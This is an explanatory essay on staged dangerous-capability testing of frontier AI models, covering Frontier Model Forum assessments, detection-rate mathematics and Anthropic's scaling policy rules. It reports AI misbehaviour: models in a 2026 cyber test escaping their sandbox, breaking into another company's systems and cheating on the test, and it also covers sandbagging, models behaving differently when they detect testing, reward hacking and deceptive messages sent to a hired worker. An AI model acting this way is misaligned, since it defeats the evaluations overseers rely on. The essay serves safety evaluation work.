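# Staged testing of frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities, and how the test environments are built

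## What dangerous-capability tests measure and why they are run in stages

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that would materially raise the risk of severe harm. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, mostly before release, as do some governments through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the tests examine whether a model can help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or do AI research or other long tasks without supervision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

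In a biological test, people with no laboratory training might try to carry out part of a laboratory procedure, one group with the model's help and another with only the internet. The testers then compare how many in each group succeed. The organism is harmless, but working with it takes much the same skills as working with a dangerous one. A common kind of cyber test has no human participants. The model gets a computer with standard software tools and has to break into another machine, which the testers have prepared, and find a piece of text hidden there. Security professionals call this a capture-the-flag task.

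Both tests measure what a model can do. Researchers use separate tests, called alignment evaluations, to study whether it would be inclined to do harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction and offers a rule of thumb that a model counts as highly dangerous if it would be able to cause extreme harm when misused or when pursuing aims its makers never intended.

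### Origins in 2023

That paper, led by researchers at Google DeepMind with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, is the usual starting point for the field. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, from offensive hacking to a model's ability to spread copies of itself, and argued that test results should govern decisions about training and release. A few such tests already existed. Before the wide release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, the Alignment Research Center, a small research group, had tested whether the models could spread on their own.

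Companies began publishing their own policies within months. Anthropic (2023) published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September and credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI followed in December with a scheme that graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical and allowed deployment only at medium or below, Axios reported in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Eleven companies have now followed Anthropic, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the same frameworks. Companies often revise these policies, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

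### Threat models

Whether a model is dangerous is too broad a question to test directly, so testers start by writing a threat model, a description of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where a model would help. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, recommends that developers write down the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how relevant the model's abilities are to each task, and the harm itself. Experts can then look for a bottleneck, a step that now stops most actors and that a capable model might remove.

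The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an association of leading AI developers, uses laboratory skill as its example. If experts believe that novices fail to make biological weapons because they cannot do the hands-on work, the question narrows to whether a person without laboratory training, who wants to cause mass casualties, could carry out the procedures with the model's help. A cyber test might measure whether a criminal gang with no skilled hackers could use the model to find and exploit a flaw in a company's network. A state intelligence service would use the same ability differently, so NIST treats such services as a separate case.

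Much depends on the experts picking the right bottleneck. In an example from the Forum's own report, they decide that the hard part is thinking up a new biological threat, and the model turns out to be bad at that. The model may still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested.

The choice of actor matters just as much. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 piece from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares each harm to a gate at some height and each actor to someone with a partly built ladder. The actor's money, expertise, equipment and access are the existing rungs, and a model can add some of the missing ones. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material, so it barely helps an ordinary person, while it might save a state with a civilian nuclear programme real effort. CSIS makes the same point about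 a recent experiment in which researchers used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. This was a real advance, but it took expert scientists, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, none of which a novice has.

These tests often measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with ordinary resources alone. The result depends on what counts as ordinary. NIST's draft counts already available AI models as part of the baseline. Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which every developer could point to the others' dangerous products and call its own harmless. Both choices are defensible, since NIST's baseline isolates what one more release changes, while Anthropic's keeps a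 long series of small changes from adding up unnoticed.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must act, usually by adding safeguards. A typical one is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's first policy set its tests to trigger somewhat below the level that worried the company, so that a model in training would not pass that level between tests.

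Showing that a model is below a threshold requires different evidence from showing that it is above. A harmful project is a chain of tasks, and it fails if any necessary task fails. A developer who finds one indispensable task that the model cannot help with has a good argument that the model is below the threshold. This is called a rule-out. An easier substitute task can also support a rule-out. For example, a model that cannot spot security flaws in short snippets of code is unlikely to find them in real software. To show that a model is above the threshold, a developer needs evidence about the whole chain, including the parts that take place in a laboratory or on somebody's live network.

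The leading models are now in a wide gap between demonstrably low and demonstrably high risk, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models have enough biological knowledge to pass most of the company's quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to resolve this, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are out by the time they finish.

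Several developers have added the safeguards to models in the gap. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, multiple companies released models with extra protections in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to build biological weapons. That is a sensible precaution, but saying that tests could not rule out a capability is a much weaker claim than saying that the model has it. Anthropic concedes that, because of its own uncertainty, it has had a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

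### Why testers look for the most a model can do

When a model fails a test, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not bring the ability out. There is good reason to worry about the second explanation. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that the same model did significantly better on some problems when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step.

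Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance. It covers prompting, software tools, extra training on the task (fine-tuning) and more computing time for each answer. How much elicitation is enough depends on the actor in the threat model. A well-funded group might retrain a stolen model, whereas an amateur would more likely copy a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) from the internet. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as over the threshold if further work costing less than 1% of the model's training cost could take it there.

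Developers train their commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and on an automated test a refusal can look the same as a lack of knowledge. But a model will often comply once someone rewords the request, so a tester who counted refusals as failures would underestimate what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum describes addressing this with "low-refusal" versions kept only for testing, sometimes with additional training in the subject of concern. Testers may also switch off the filters that screen a released model's inputs and outputs.

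Nobody can prove that they have found the upper limit of a model's capabilities, as Anthropic admitted in 2023. A rule-out means only that a particular team could not get the model to show a capability with the tools and time it had. Users will keep finding better techniques after release, so the Forum suggests leaving a margin for improvement or giving results an expiry date.

Testers work with a model at its most capable and least restrained, without some or all of the public version's protections. The test environment must therefore provide the protection, usually through a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a model can act without reaching other systems.

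### The case for stages

The most realistic tests are too expensive to run on every model. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can finish a set of mostly automated benchmarks within days, and that closer testing of particular bottlenecks takes a few days to a couple of weeks. It calls realistic simulations of an attack, such as controlled trials with novices, extremely resource-intensive and doubts that developers could always run them. Experts are also scarce, because knowledge of how someone would actually make a biological weapon is closely guarded, and a software company may have no access to anyone who has it.

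Some tests are also dangerous to run. When the Alignment Research Center examined GPT-4, it used the model to write deceptive messages that went to a real worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues cited this as a mild example and warned of a much worse one: a badly managed test of self-replication could end with the model spreading copies of itself. Test questions and elicitation methods can also be dangerous if they reach someone who wants to train a model for harm.

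Staged evaluation uses inexpensive tests to determine whether a model needs more expensive and realistic ones. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this, since a model that did poorly on a simple multiple-choice test could skip the thorough version. NIST also recommends starting with inexpensive tests that might show the model lacks the dangerous ability, then moving to precise ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. The Frontier Model Forum sorts the common methods into three kinds of assessment, ranging from comparison with older models to simulated attacks.

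Such screening can let a dangerous model through without a full test, or send a harmless one for full testing. A dangerous model slips through when elicitation was poor or when the screening test does not cover its new ability. For example, a model that could follow laboratory work through a camera might deserve close attention even with mediocre scores on written questions. Harmless models are commonly sent for full testing because written tests are much easier than the real tasks. NIST warns that a simple benchmark may suggest a danger that disappears under more rigorous and realistic conditions.

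An unnecessary full test wastes money, expert time and perhaps some weeks before launch, while a missed capability could contribute to a catastrophe. The Forum writes that developers may therefore err on the side of testing too many models. This seems right, but once every new model passes the screening test, a condition known as saturation, the test no longer rules any out. The developer then has to run the expensive tests each time or assume the model has the dangerous capability and add safeguards. Anthropic's account of its biology tests suggests that the strongest models have more or less reached that point, so staging now saves the most effort on weaker models, which were the least worrying.

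### What a test environment has to do

The quality of a full threat test depends on its environment, which must contain the model, resemble the real threat, and give a score that reflects the model's ability.

Containment is hardest in cyber tests because the skill being tested is also the skill needed to escape. In biology tests, a physical gap remains between a model's instructions and a working pathogen, and testers can widen it by using a harmless organism, but hacking tests have no such gap. In July 2026, models taking a cyber test at OpenAI escaped from their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test, so the escape also compromised the score.

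Scores sometimes overstate a model's ability because it reached a high mark in a way the designers did not intend, which is known as reward hacking. They can also be too low. Bengio and colleagues report that experiments have produced sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and behave differently in each. A more lifelike environment should make the test harder to recognise.

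But realistic tests are harder to contain. A real attacker's model would have internet access and up-to-date tools, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a model performs differently on the same test with and without them. Testers who cut the connection may therefore underestimate the model, while those who leave it open rely on weaker barriers around a system they have deliberately made as capable as possible. Realism is also hard to achieve in trials with people, because a well-run trial gives participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone. After the containment failures of 2026, CSIS concluded that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real networks or advanced laboratories and should not try to, and that testers should publish the limits of their results along with the scores.

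## The Frontier Model Forum's three kinds of assessment

The fullest public description of a staged design is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025 as the first in a series on how developers put their safety policies into practice. It describes methods that member companies use or are developing, mostly without saying which company does what, and nobody has to follow it. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's executive director told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

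The Forum describes three kinds of assessment. A relative capability assessment is a screening test in which testers compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that most would-be attackers lack. A threat simulation assessment is a full threat test in which testers act out a large part of an attack under safe conditions. In the simplest version of the scheme, a model goes on to the next assessment only if the previous one did not show that the model's risk without safeguards was acceptably low.

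### Choosing which models to test

Most of the models a large developer trains are far from the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some companies skip capability assessments for models trained with less than a set amount of compute, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). They make exceptions for specialised models. For example, a model trained mainly on biological sequences might need careful assessment even if it used little compute.

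Above the floor, the people who run the assessments work with researchers to predict which training runs will produce a large jump in ability. They consider how much compute each run will use, whether the company plans a major launch, what kinds of input the model will handle, and whether a new algorithm will get more out of the same compute. If they expect a model to stay well below the frontier on broad measures, such as the graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark, they usually don't assess it either.

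Forecasts can be wrong, so some developers also monitor models during training. They track leading indicators, which are measurements that take few resources and might reveal an unexpected jump in ability early. One is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers can measure it on scientific writing before the model is ready for ordinary benchmarks. Nobody can yet translate a given gain on such a measure into a real-world ability, but a sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models is a good reason to investigate.

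If further tests confirm a dangerous ability, the developer can tighten security for the rest of the training run and restrict who uses the model inside the company. These precautions matter before release because a capable adversary could steal a half-trained model, and an autonomous model could do something unexpected even in a controlled setting.

An unexpectedly low score can also lead to closer checks, since the test may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). In April 2025 the Forum did not think that models sandbagged of their own accord often enough to be a significant risk. That judgement is less secure now that models often recognise when they are being tested.

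### Comparison with an earlier model

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new general-purpose model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Testers start by giving the new model and an older one the same questions. The Forum's examples of question sets include LAB-Bench, which covers practical tasks in biology research, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers knowledge related to what a weapon maker might want. The testers have to prompt both models the same way, check that the answers were not in the training data, and make sure a low score does not come from refusals.

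The assessment can end at this stage if the new model scores consistently below one that the company has judged safe without safeguards. It can also end if the new model is about as capable as one that the company made safe with particular safeguards, provided the new model will get similar ones. A modest improvement over the older model may also be acceptable if both are so far from the capability threshold that even a large measurement error would not matter.

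This reasoning no longer holds closer to the threshold, where a few extra points on a benchmark could reflect a meaningful step towards a dangerous ability, so the developer moves the model on to a bottleneck assessment. The comparison is most useful for clearing smaller models and minor updates, because a company's new flagship model will normally outscore everything the company has built before. The comparison takes days because it is mostly automated.

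If testers compare each model only with the one before it, a series of small, acceptable improvements could add up to a large one that nobody has examined. The Forum says many developers may set in advance an amount of improvement, or a period of time, after which a model gets a fuller assessment however safe it looks. The Forum presents this practice as protection against sudden jumps, but it would also help with gradual improvements.

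The Forum concedes that people rarely check properly whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Companies also run the same benchmark with different software and scoring, so comparing their models' scores may mean little. Old scores are no guide to an entirely new ability, such as operating a computer, so experts have to judge whether that ability would help an attacker.

### Testing a bottleneck

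Suppose the new model outscores the old one by a worrying margin, and the company's experts believe that novices mostly fail because they cannot work out why an experiment went wrong. Testers could then give the model virology troubleshooting questions, some with images, and compare its answers with those of medical professionals.

The Forum suggests expert performance as a natural threshold. If a novice using the model still does much worse than a specialist with a doctorate, the developer can conclude that the bottleneck remains and stop there. As the Forum acknowledges, this assumes that help short of expert level is not dangerous. The reasoning has another gap, because a question-and-answer test measures the model alone, while the criterion concerns a novice working with it. A novice may not notice a fault, or may describe it badly. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that the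 model would be little help, but a high score doesn't show how much of the model's knowledge a novice could use.

When a model gets past every bottleneck the experts can identify, the developer either adds precautionary safeguards or goes on to a threat simulation. A bottleneck assessment usually takes a couple of weeks, but it can take longer if early results are unclear. Some developers are trying to start sooner by testing a copy saved during training, then using automated measurements to check that the final model has not changed too much, but the Forum does not consider this method reliable yet.

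If the experts have chosen the wrong bottleneck, better prompting and more test questions will not correct the mistake. Even a well-chosen test can go out of date, because a model that fails it today might pass next month with a newly released tool. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, addresses this problem. Specialised biology software used to require a user who could choose the right program, prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs. The brief cites a RAND study as evidence that AI agents can already do some of the work of choosing and operating these programs. It recommends testing agents and tools together, because the combination may have abilities that testers would miss by examining each separately.

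Attackers can also combine two models. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, one model is good at generating ideas but struggles with the details of carrying them out, and another has the opposite strengths. Tested alone, each model would fail at one bottleneck, so its developer could reasonably clear it, but someone with access to both would face neither bottleneck. This is hard for any one company to fix, because the second model may belong to a competitor or may not exist yet.

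### Simulating the threat

If the model has also matched the experts at troubleshooting, the next step is a controlled trial in which biology novices attempt technical tasks relevant to engineering a pathogen, some with the model and some without. In the cyber equivalent, which has no human participants, the model tries to find new flaws in test software and combine them into a complete attack.

The main advantage of a trial is that it does not depend on anyone having picked the right bottleneck. If novices with the model do no better than novices without it, it matters much less whether the experts were right about which step is hardest. The inquiry can end if a model that did well on narrow tests is of little use in realistic conditions, or if it increases risk only slightly.

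To estimate risk, analysts have to combine the difference in success rates with estimates of how many people might attempt an attack, how likely they are to try, and how often they would succeed outside the trial. The Forum says there is no consensus on how to do this. If the model does help substantially, no further assessment follows, and developers can use the results to estimate the danger and judge whether their planned safeguards would be enough.

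Small trials are especially likely to miss a real effect. Suppose 2 of 20 people succeed without the model and 5 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate has more than doubled, which would be alarming if it were real, but if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. A developer could honestly report no statistically significant effect and still have a dangerous model. The Forum advises caution with negative results because a larger trial or a slightly different scenario might reveal an effect.

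The Frontier Model Forum gives no typical duration for threat simulations. Because they cost so much, it suggests running them periodically to measure how much the current generation of AI helps novices, then applying the result to representative models. The simulations can also improve the cheaper tests. If researchers learn which troubleshooting score corresponds to real help in the laboratory, they can use that score as a trigger for later models, even after the model in the simulation is obsolete.

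### When the stages overlap

The Forum presents this sequence as a conceptual framework and says that real assessments are often less orderly. Developers may run different kinds of test in parallel or return to an earlier one. They might run a trial with novices to check their assumptions about bottlenecks, whatever the other tests have found. Some release a model to a limited group, with safeguards strong enough for the worst plausible result, while they finish the detailed tests.

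Developers have good reason not to rely on a strict sequence, because a dangerous model that is wrongly cleared at the start never reaches the better tests. Suppose that each of the three assessments would catch a dangerous model 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If testing stops whenever an assessment clears the model, the developer will correctly identify a dangerous model only 73% of the time.

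This adds to the Forum's reasons for sending too many models on from the benchmark comparison, which are that missing a capability could be harmful and that benchmarks are unreliable near the threshold. But in the same example, a screening test that caught 99% of dangerous models would raise the overall figure only to 80%, because the bottleneck assessment and the trial would still miss some.

### A mathematical model of missed dangers

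A few months before the Forum's report, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) at Teesside University developed a formal model of how testing falls behind. Their paper, *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, places every AI system on a single scale of danger. Testers cannot see a system's true level, *y*, so they estimate it as the highest level that any test reveals. This estimate is a lower bound.

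How good that estimate is depends on the sensitivity of the tests, *r*, which can differ from one level of danger to another. The probability that testing reveals nothing above some level *x* is

exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*.

If sensitivity is constant, this simplifies to exp(−*r*(*y* − *x*)). For example, with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a system five units past the threshold, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is exp(−2.5), or about 8%.

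The researchers use this formula to calculate the bias (the gap between the average estimate and the true level), the likelihood of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold, and the expected delay before detection. Their main example uses a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. A sensitive set of tests detects the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. A set with a quarter of the sensitivity takes 1.5 steps when it detects the crossing, and has just under a 10% chance of missing it.

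That is a fairly good result for weak tests, but it depends on the tests being equally sensitive at every level. Bova and colleagues then suppose that nobody has the resources to build good tests for dangers above level 6, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 there. The weaker set now misses the crossing 40% of the time, and even the strong set misses it about 10% of the time. If the threshold is above the point where good testing stops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

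They identify two ways a testing programme can fail. Its estimate of danger can fall further behind as systems improve, or testers can be late to notice that a system has crossed a threshold because they focused on dangers below it and neglected those above it. Testing only for dangers above the threshold would leave little time to prepare, because nobody would see the danger approaching. They recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the level of current systems and tests for more severe dangers.

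They discuss competition more than any other cause of failure. A company racing to release first spends less on new tests. Its old tests stay accurate for a while, so the problem goes unnoticed until models become too capable for them. Developers may also dismiss early warnings as false alarms, especially near a deadline, or report only the risk measured with safeguards in place.

The Forum's scheme looks vulnerable to the late-detection failure. Benchmarks are plentiful and cheap, but they are most useful for models well below the threshold. The trials that could measure danger above the threshold are so expensive that developers may not run them for each model. If they don't, testing would be least sensitive for the models above the threshold, which matter most.

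The mathematics cannot be used to decide how many models a developer should send on for further tests. It leaves out false alarms, which are the main drawback of a cautious screening test, and it treats danger as a single quantity, whereas a real model may be good at biology and poor at hacking. The researchers also looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models, and found it hard to infer how sensitive those evaluations were. The percentages are therefore only illustrative, but the conclusion that a gap in testing just above the threshold is damaging does not depend on the exact figures.

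### How much capability is too much

All of this presupposes a threshold, but the Frontier Model Forum admits that its 2025 report gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to call for safeguards. This is a large omission in a staged design, because developers decide whether to stop testing after the benchmark comparison partly by how close a model is to the threshold. A vague threshold therefore makes the earlier decisions vague as well.

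A few weeks later, in May 2025, the Forum reported in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* that its members had converged on much the same biological threshold, based on significant help to non-experts. However, every company described the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum found no agreed meaning for these words. Companies also measured the help against different baselines. OpenAI compared a model with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, while Amazon used whatever was publicly available at the time. The same trial could therefore put a model over one company's threshold and under another's.

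In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum distinguished two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if a developer released the model without extra safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold concerns whether a model with that ability is safe enough to release once the safeguards are in place. Crossing a capability threshold therefore need not prevent a release, but each developer must still decide how much remaining risk to accept.

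The Frontier Model Forum applied the scheme to cyberattacks in February 2026. Much as in 2025, it suggested that developers might begin with a compute threshold and then compare the model with a reference model. It recommended bottleneck assessments for skills such as finding previously unknown software flaws. It also repeated, almost word for word, its statement about biology from nine months earlier that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold.

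Later work has mostly added conditions under which to test models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that a model's safety behaviour in English may not carry over to other languages, and recommends testing the model separately from the finished product to find out which one causes a failure. The Forum's *Publications* page lists no revised edition of the 2025 report, so developers still have to write their own rules for when a model needs the expensive tests.

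## Anthropic's rules for when a model needs comprehensive testing

Since September 2023, Anthropic has had a published rule for when a model needs comprehensive testing, and it has rewritten the rule twice. The most detailed version is in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025 and kept the testing rules of October 2024. Under this version, staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to be comprehensively assessed. If it wasn't, Anthropic did no further testing.

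Anthropic did all this to decide which set of safeguards, or AI Safety Level (ASL), a model needed. ASL-2, the standard for all its models when it wrote version 2.2, included training the model to refuse harmful requests and securing it against most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required defences against people who keep trying to misuse the model, and much stronger protection for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A comprehensive assessment had to show that ASL-2 was still enough.

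### The fourfold rule

A model counted as notably more capable if automated tests in risky subjects showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

Effective compute expresses a model's ability as the amount of computation that older methods would have needed to reach it. A K-fold increase means the new model, before fine-tuning, does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with K times the training compute. Suppose every doubling of compute added five points to earlier models' scores on a set of biology and coding tests. A new model that scores ten points above the old one has gained the equivalent of two doublings, so its effective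 compute is four times as high. The figure is the same whether the company used four times the compute or used twice as much with an algorithm twice as efficient.

Anthropic compares each new model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, rather than with its immediate predecessor. Suppose model A had a comprehensive assessment in January, and model B arrives in March with three times A's effective compute. B needs no further testing. Model C arrives in May with 1.5 times B's effective compute, which is 4.5 times A's, so it gets the full assessment. If Anthropic had compared C only with B, C would not have had one.

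Without B and C, A would still have needed comprehensive testing again in July, even with its weights unchanged. Anthropic could not measure the gains from better prompting and software, so it required retesting after a set amount of time.

At the recent pace of progress, a company would reach the fourfold and six-month triggers at about the same time. Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train leading models had been growing 4.2-fold a year and the efficiency of the algorithms 2.8-fold. Multiplied together, these give growth of nearly twelvefold a year, and at that pace a fourfold rise takes just under seven months. A company would have to progress more than sixteenfold a year to reach the fourfold trigger first.

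The weak point of these rules was the measurement of effective compute, which Anthropic called a fairly new concept and said it did not yet know how best to track, describing this as an open research question. It planned to average performance over a weighted mix of datasets, which could hide a large jump in one dangerous subject. The definition also covered only a model's performance before fine-tuning, so improvements from later training, however large, fell under the six-month rule.

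### What the comprehensive assessment had to show

Anthropic had to use four kinds of evidence to show that a model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, even if outsiders improved it with techniques available to a moderately resourced group.

Anthropic first had to map its threat models and make a compelling case that the routes to harm it left untested did not carry substantial risk. Its evaluations then had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the skills needed to carry out the threats. Staff had to explain the results and check that low scores were not caused by flaws in the tests. When eliciting the model's capabilities, they had to assume that attackers might jailbreak or steal it, so they tested versions without safety training and, at a minimum, fine-tuned them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Finally, they had to forecast how much further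 training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of tests. Anthropic accepted informal forecasts because nobody knew how to make precise ones.

Ideally, all this would take about a month. Staff then wrote up the case in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it was good enough. If they chose to release the model, they had to share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

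If Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it, move it to ASL-3, and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that it did not need ASL-4. This default is probably the best idea in the policy, because a developer that adds safeguards only when tests prove danger has a reason to run weak tests. Under Anthropic's rule, a weak test left the developer with the more expensive safeguards. Anthropic expected that it might spend a substantial period with models that it could not clear, even though they were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

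The default was practical only while Anthropic could implement the next level of safeguards. Anthropic had described ASL-3 in detail, but for ASL-4 it mostly promised to add information later.

### The 2–8 hour checkpoint

Two of the thresholds in version 2.2 concerned AI research. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, counting gains from fine-tuning and similar methods. It set AI R&D-5 at two years of such growth in a single year, which is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

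Testing for either ability directly would be slow and hard, so Anthropic used an easier test to decide when to start. The checkpoint was the ability to do, without help, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. If a model fell short of this, Anthropic considered both research thresholds ruled out. Once a model reached the checkpoint, the company would start testing for the full thresholds, publish an update on its progress, and aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so.

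An afternoon's programming is easier than a researcher's job, so failing this test rules out that a model can replace a researcher. A model that passes may still be poor at choosing what to study or noticing that a result is wrong.

The 2023 policy treated such abilities as a threshold. It described them as early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help, and reaching them would have automatically triggered ASL-3. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint, saying it no longer believed that those abilities, at the levels it had first considered, called for ASL-3.

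### First-year lapses and outside criticism

When Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024, it also listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the original policy:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, which could be read as requiring an update.
- Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
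- In one subject, staff had not designed the tests to leave the required safety margin, a sixfold rise in effective compute between the test's alarm and the dangerous level.

Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than minimal risk. The three days hardly matter, but the missing elicitation is more worrying. Some people did not believe Anthropic's statement that the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" was low. An employee who had worked on the policy then said more carefully that the tests had significantly under-elicited the models, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation would not have pushed them over.

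Some of the lapses disappeared because Anthropic changed its rules. It extended the deadline to six months, saying the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also dropped the fixed budget for elicitation, and it dropped the sixfold margin because it could not predict margins with any confidence. I don't think these changes were unreasonable, but they removed some of the few numbers outsiders could have checked.

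Critics outside the company thought version 2.0 was loose about both timing and tests. Anthropic promised to run the preliminary assessment "routinely" but gave no interval, and a six-month trigger has no effect until someone checks whether it has been met. The same employee replied that the rule already meant a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. One critic accepted that this was the intention but wanted a commitment that outsiders could hold the company to. The critic was right about the wording, and version 2.2 still said "routinely" seven months later.

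One critic of the testing rules complained that decisions about a model now depended on judgement. Under the 2023 policy, a 50% success rate on a set of autonomy tasks would have triggered stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 set no such scores, and the chief executive, who had strong commercial reasons to release, made the final decision. Another reader replied that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that executives could only accept or reject a case that staff had already made. The critic withdrew part of the objection but still thought the old triggers had depended more on test results. Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

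Some critics wanted outside auditors to settle such questions. Anthropic staff answered that no organisation could yet do the job. Staff at METR, an obvious candidate, thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2025 Anthropic used the default for the first time. It could not show that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was safely below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its evidence, which included a trial with human participants, did not show that the model was above the threshold either. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. To meet that standard, it had developed classifiers, separate AI models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. The company later said it had done this at reasonable cost.

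The rule worked roughly as written, but Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that same month. Version 2.2 excluded theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning people who already have lasting access to the systems that handle the weights, or can request temporary access. Before that, the only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is decent, but a promised safeguard is less valuable if the company can narrow it in the month it first has to apply it.

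The research thresholds were more difficult to assess. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to produce an affirmative case, a written argument that identifies the main risks from a model with its own goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level.

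Anthropic did some of that work anyway. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 with the announcement. This was a sensible precaution, but the company had not treated doubt consistently. Doubt had been enough for it to place Opus 4 over the threshold, yet it kept Opus 4.6 under the threshold while acknowledging that doubt was growing. The policy had no test for when a subjective judgement that a model is under the threshold becomes too weak to count, so the difference depended on the judgement of the people deciding.

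### Version 3 and its new triggers

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole scheme with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which centres on a Risk Report that the company must publish every three to six months. Each report covers every public model, along with any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. In it, Anthropic describes its capability tests, alignment tests and safeguards, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The new policy has no preliminary assessment, no fourfold rule and no default for models that the company cannot clear.

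Anthropic's rules require a new analysis between Risk Reports in two cases. The first is the public release of a model "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report. The second is a finding that an internal model poses enough additional risk to belong in a report, after which Anthropic has 30 days to publish. Internal models that carry out large-scale research with full autonomy always meet this second condition.

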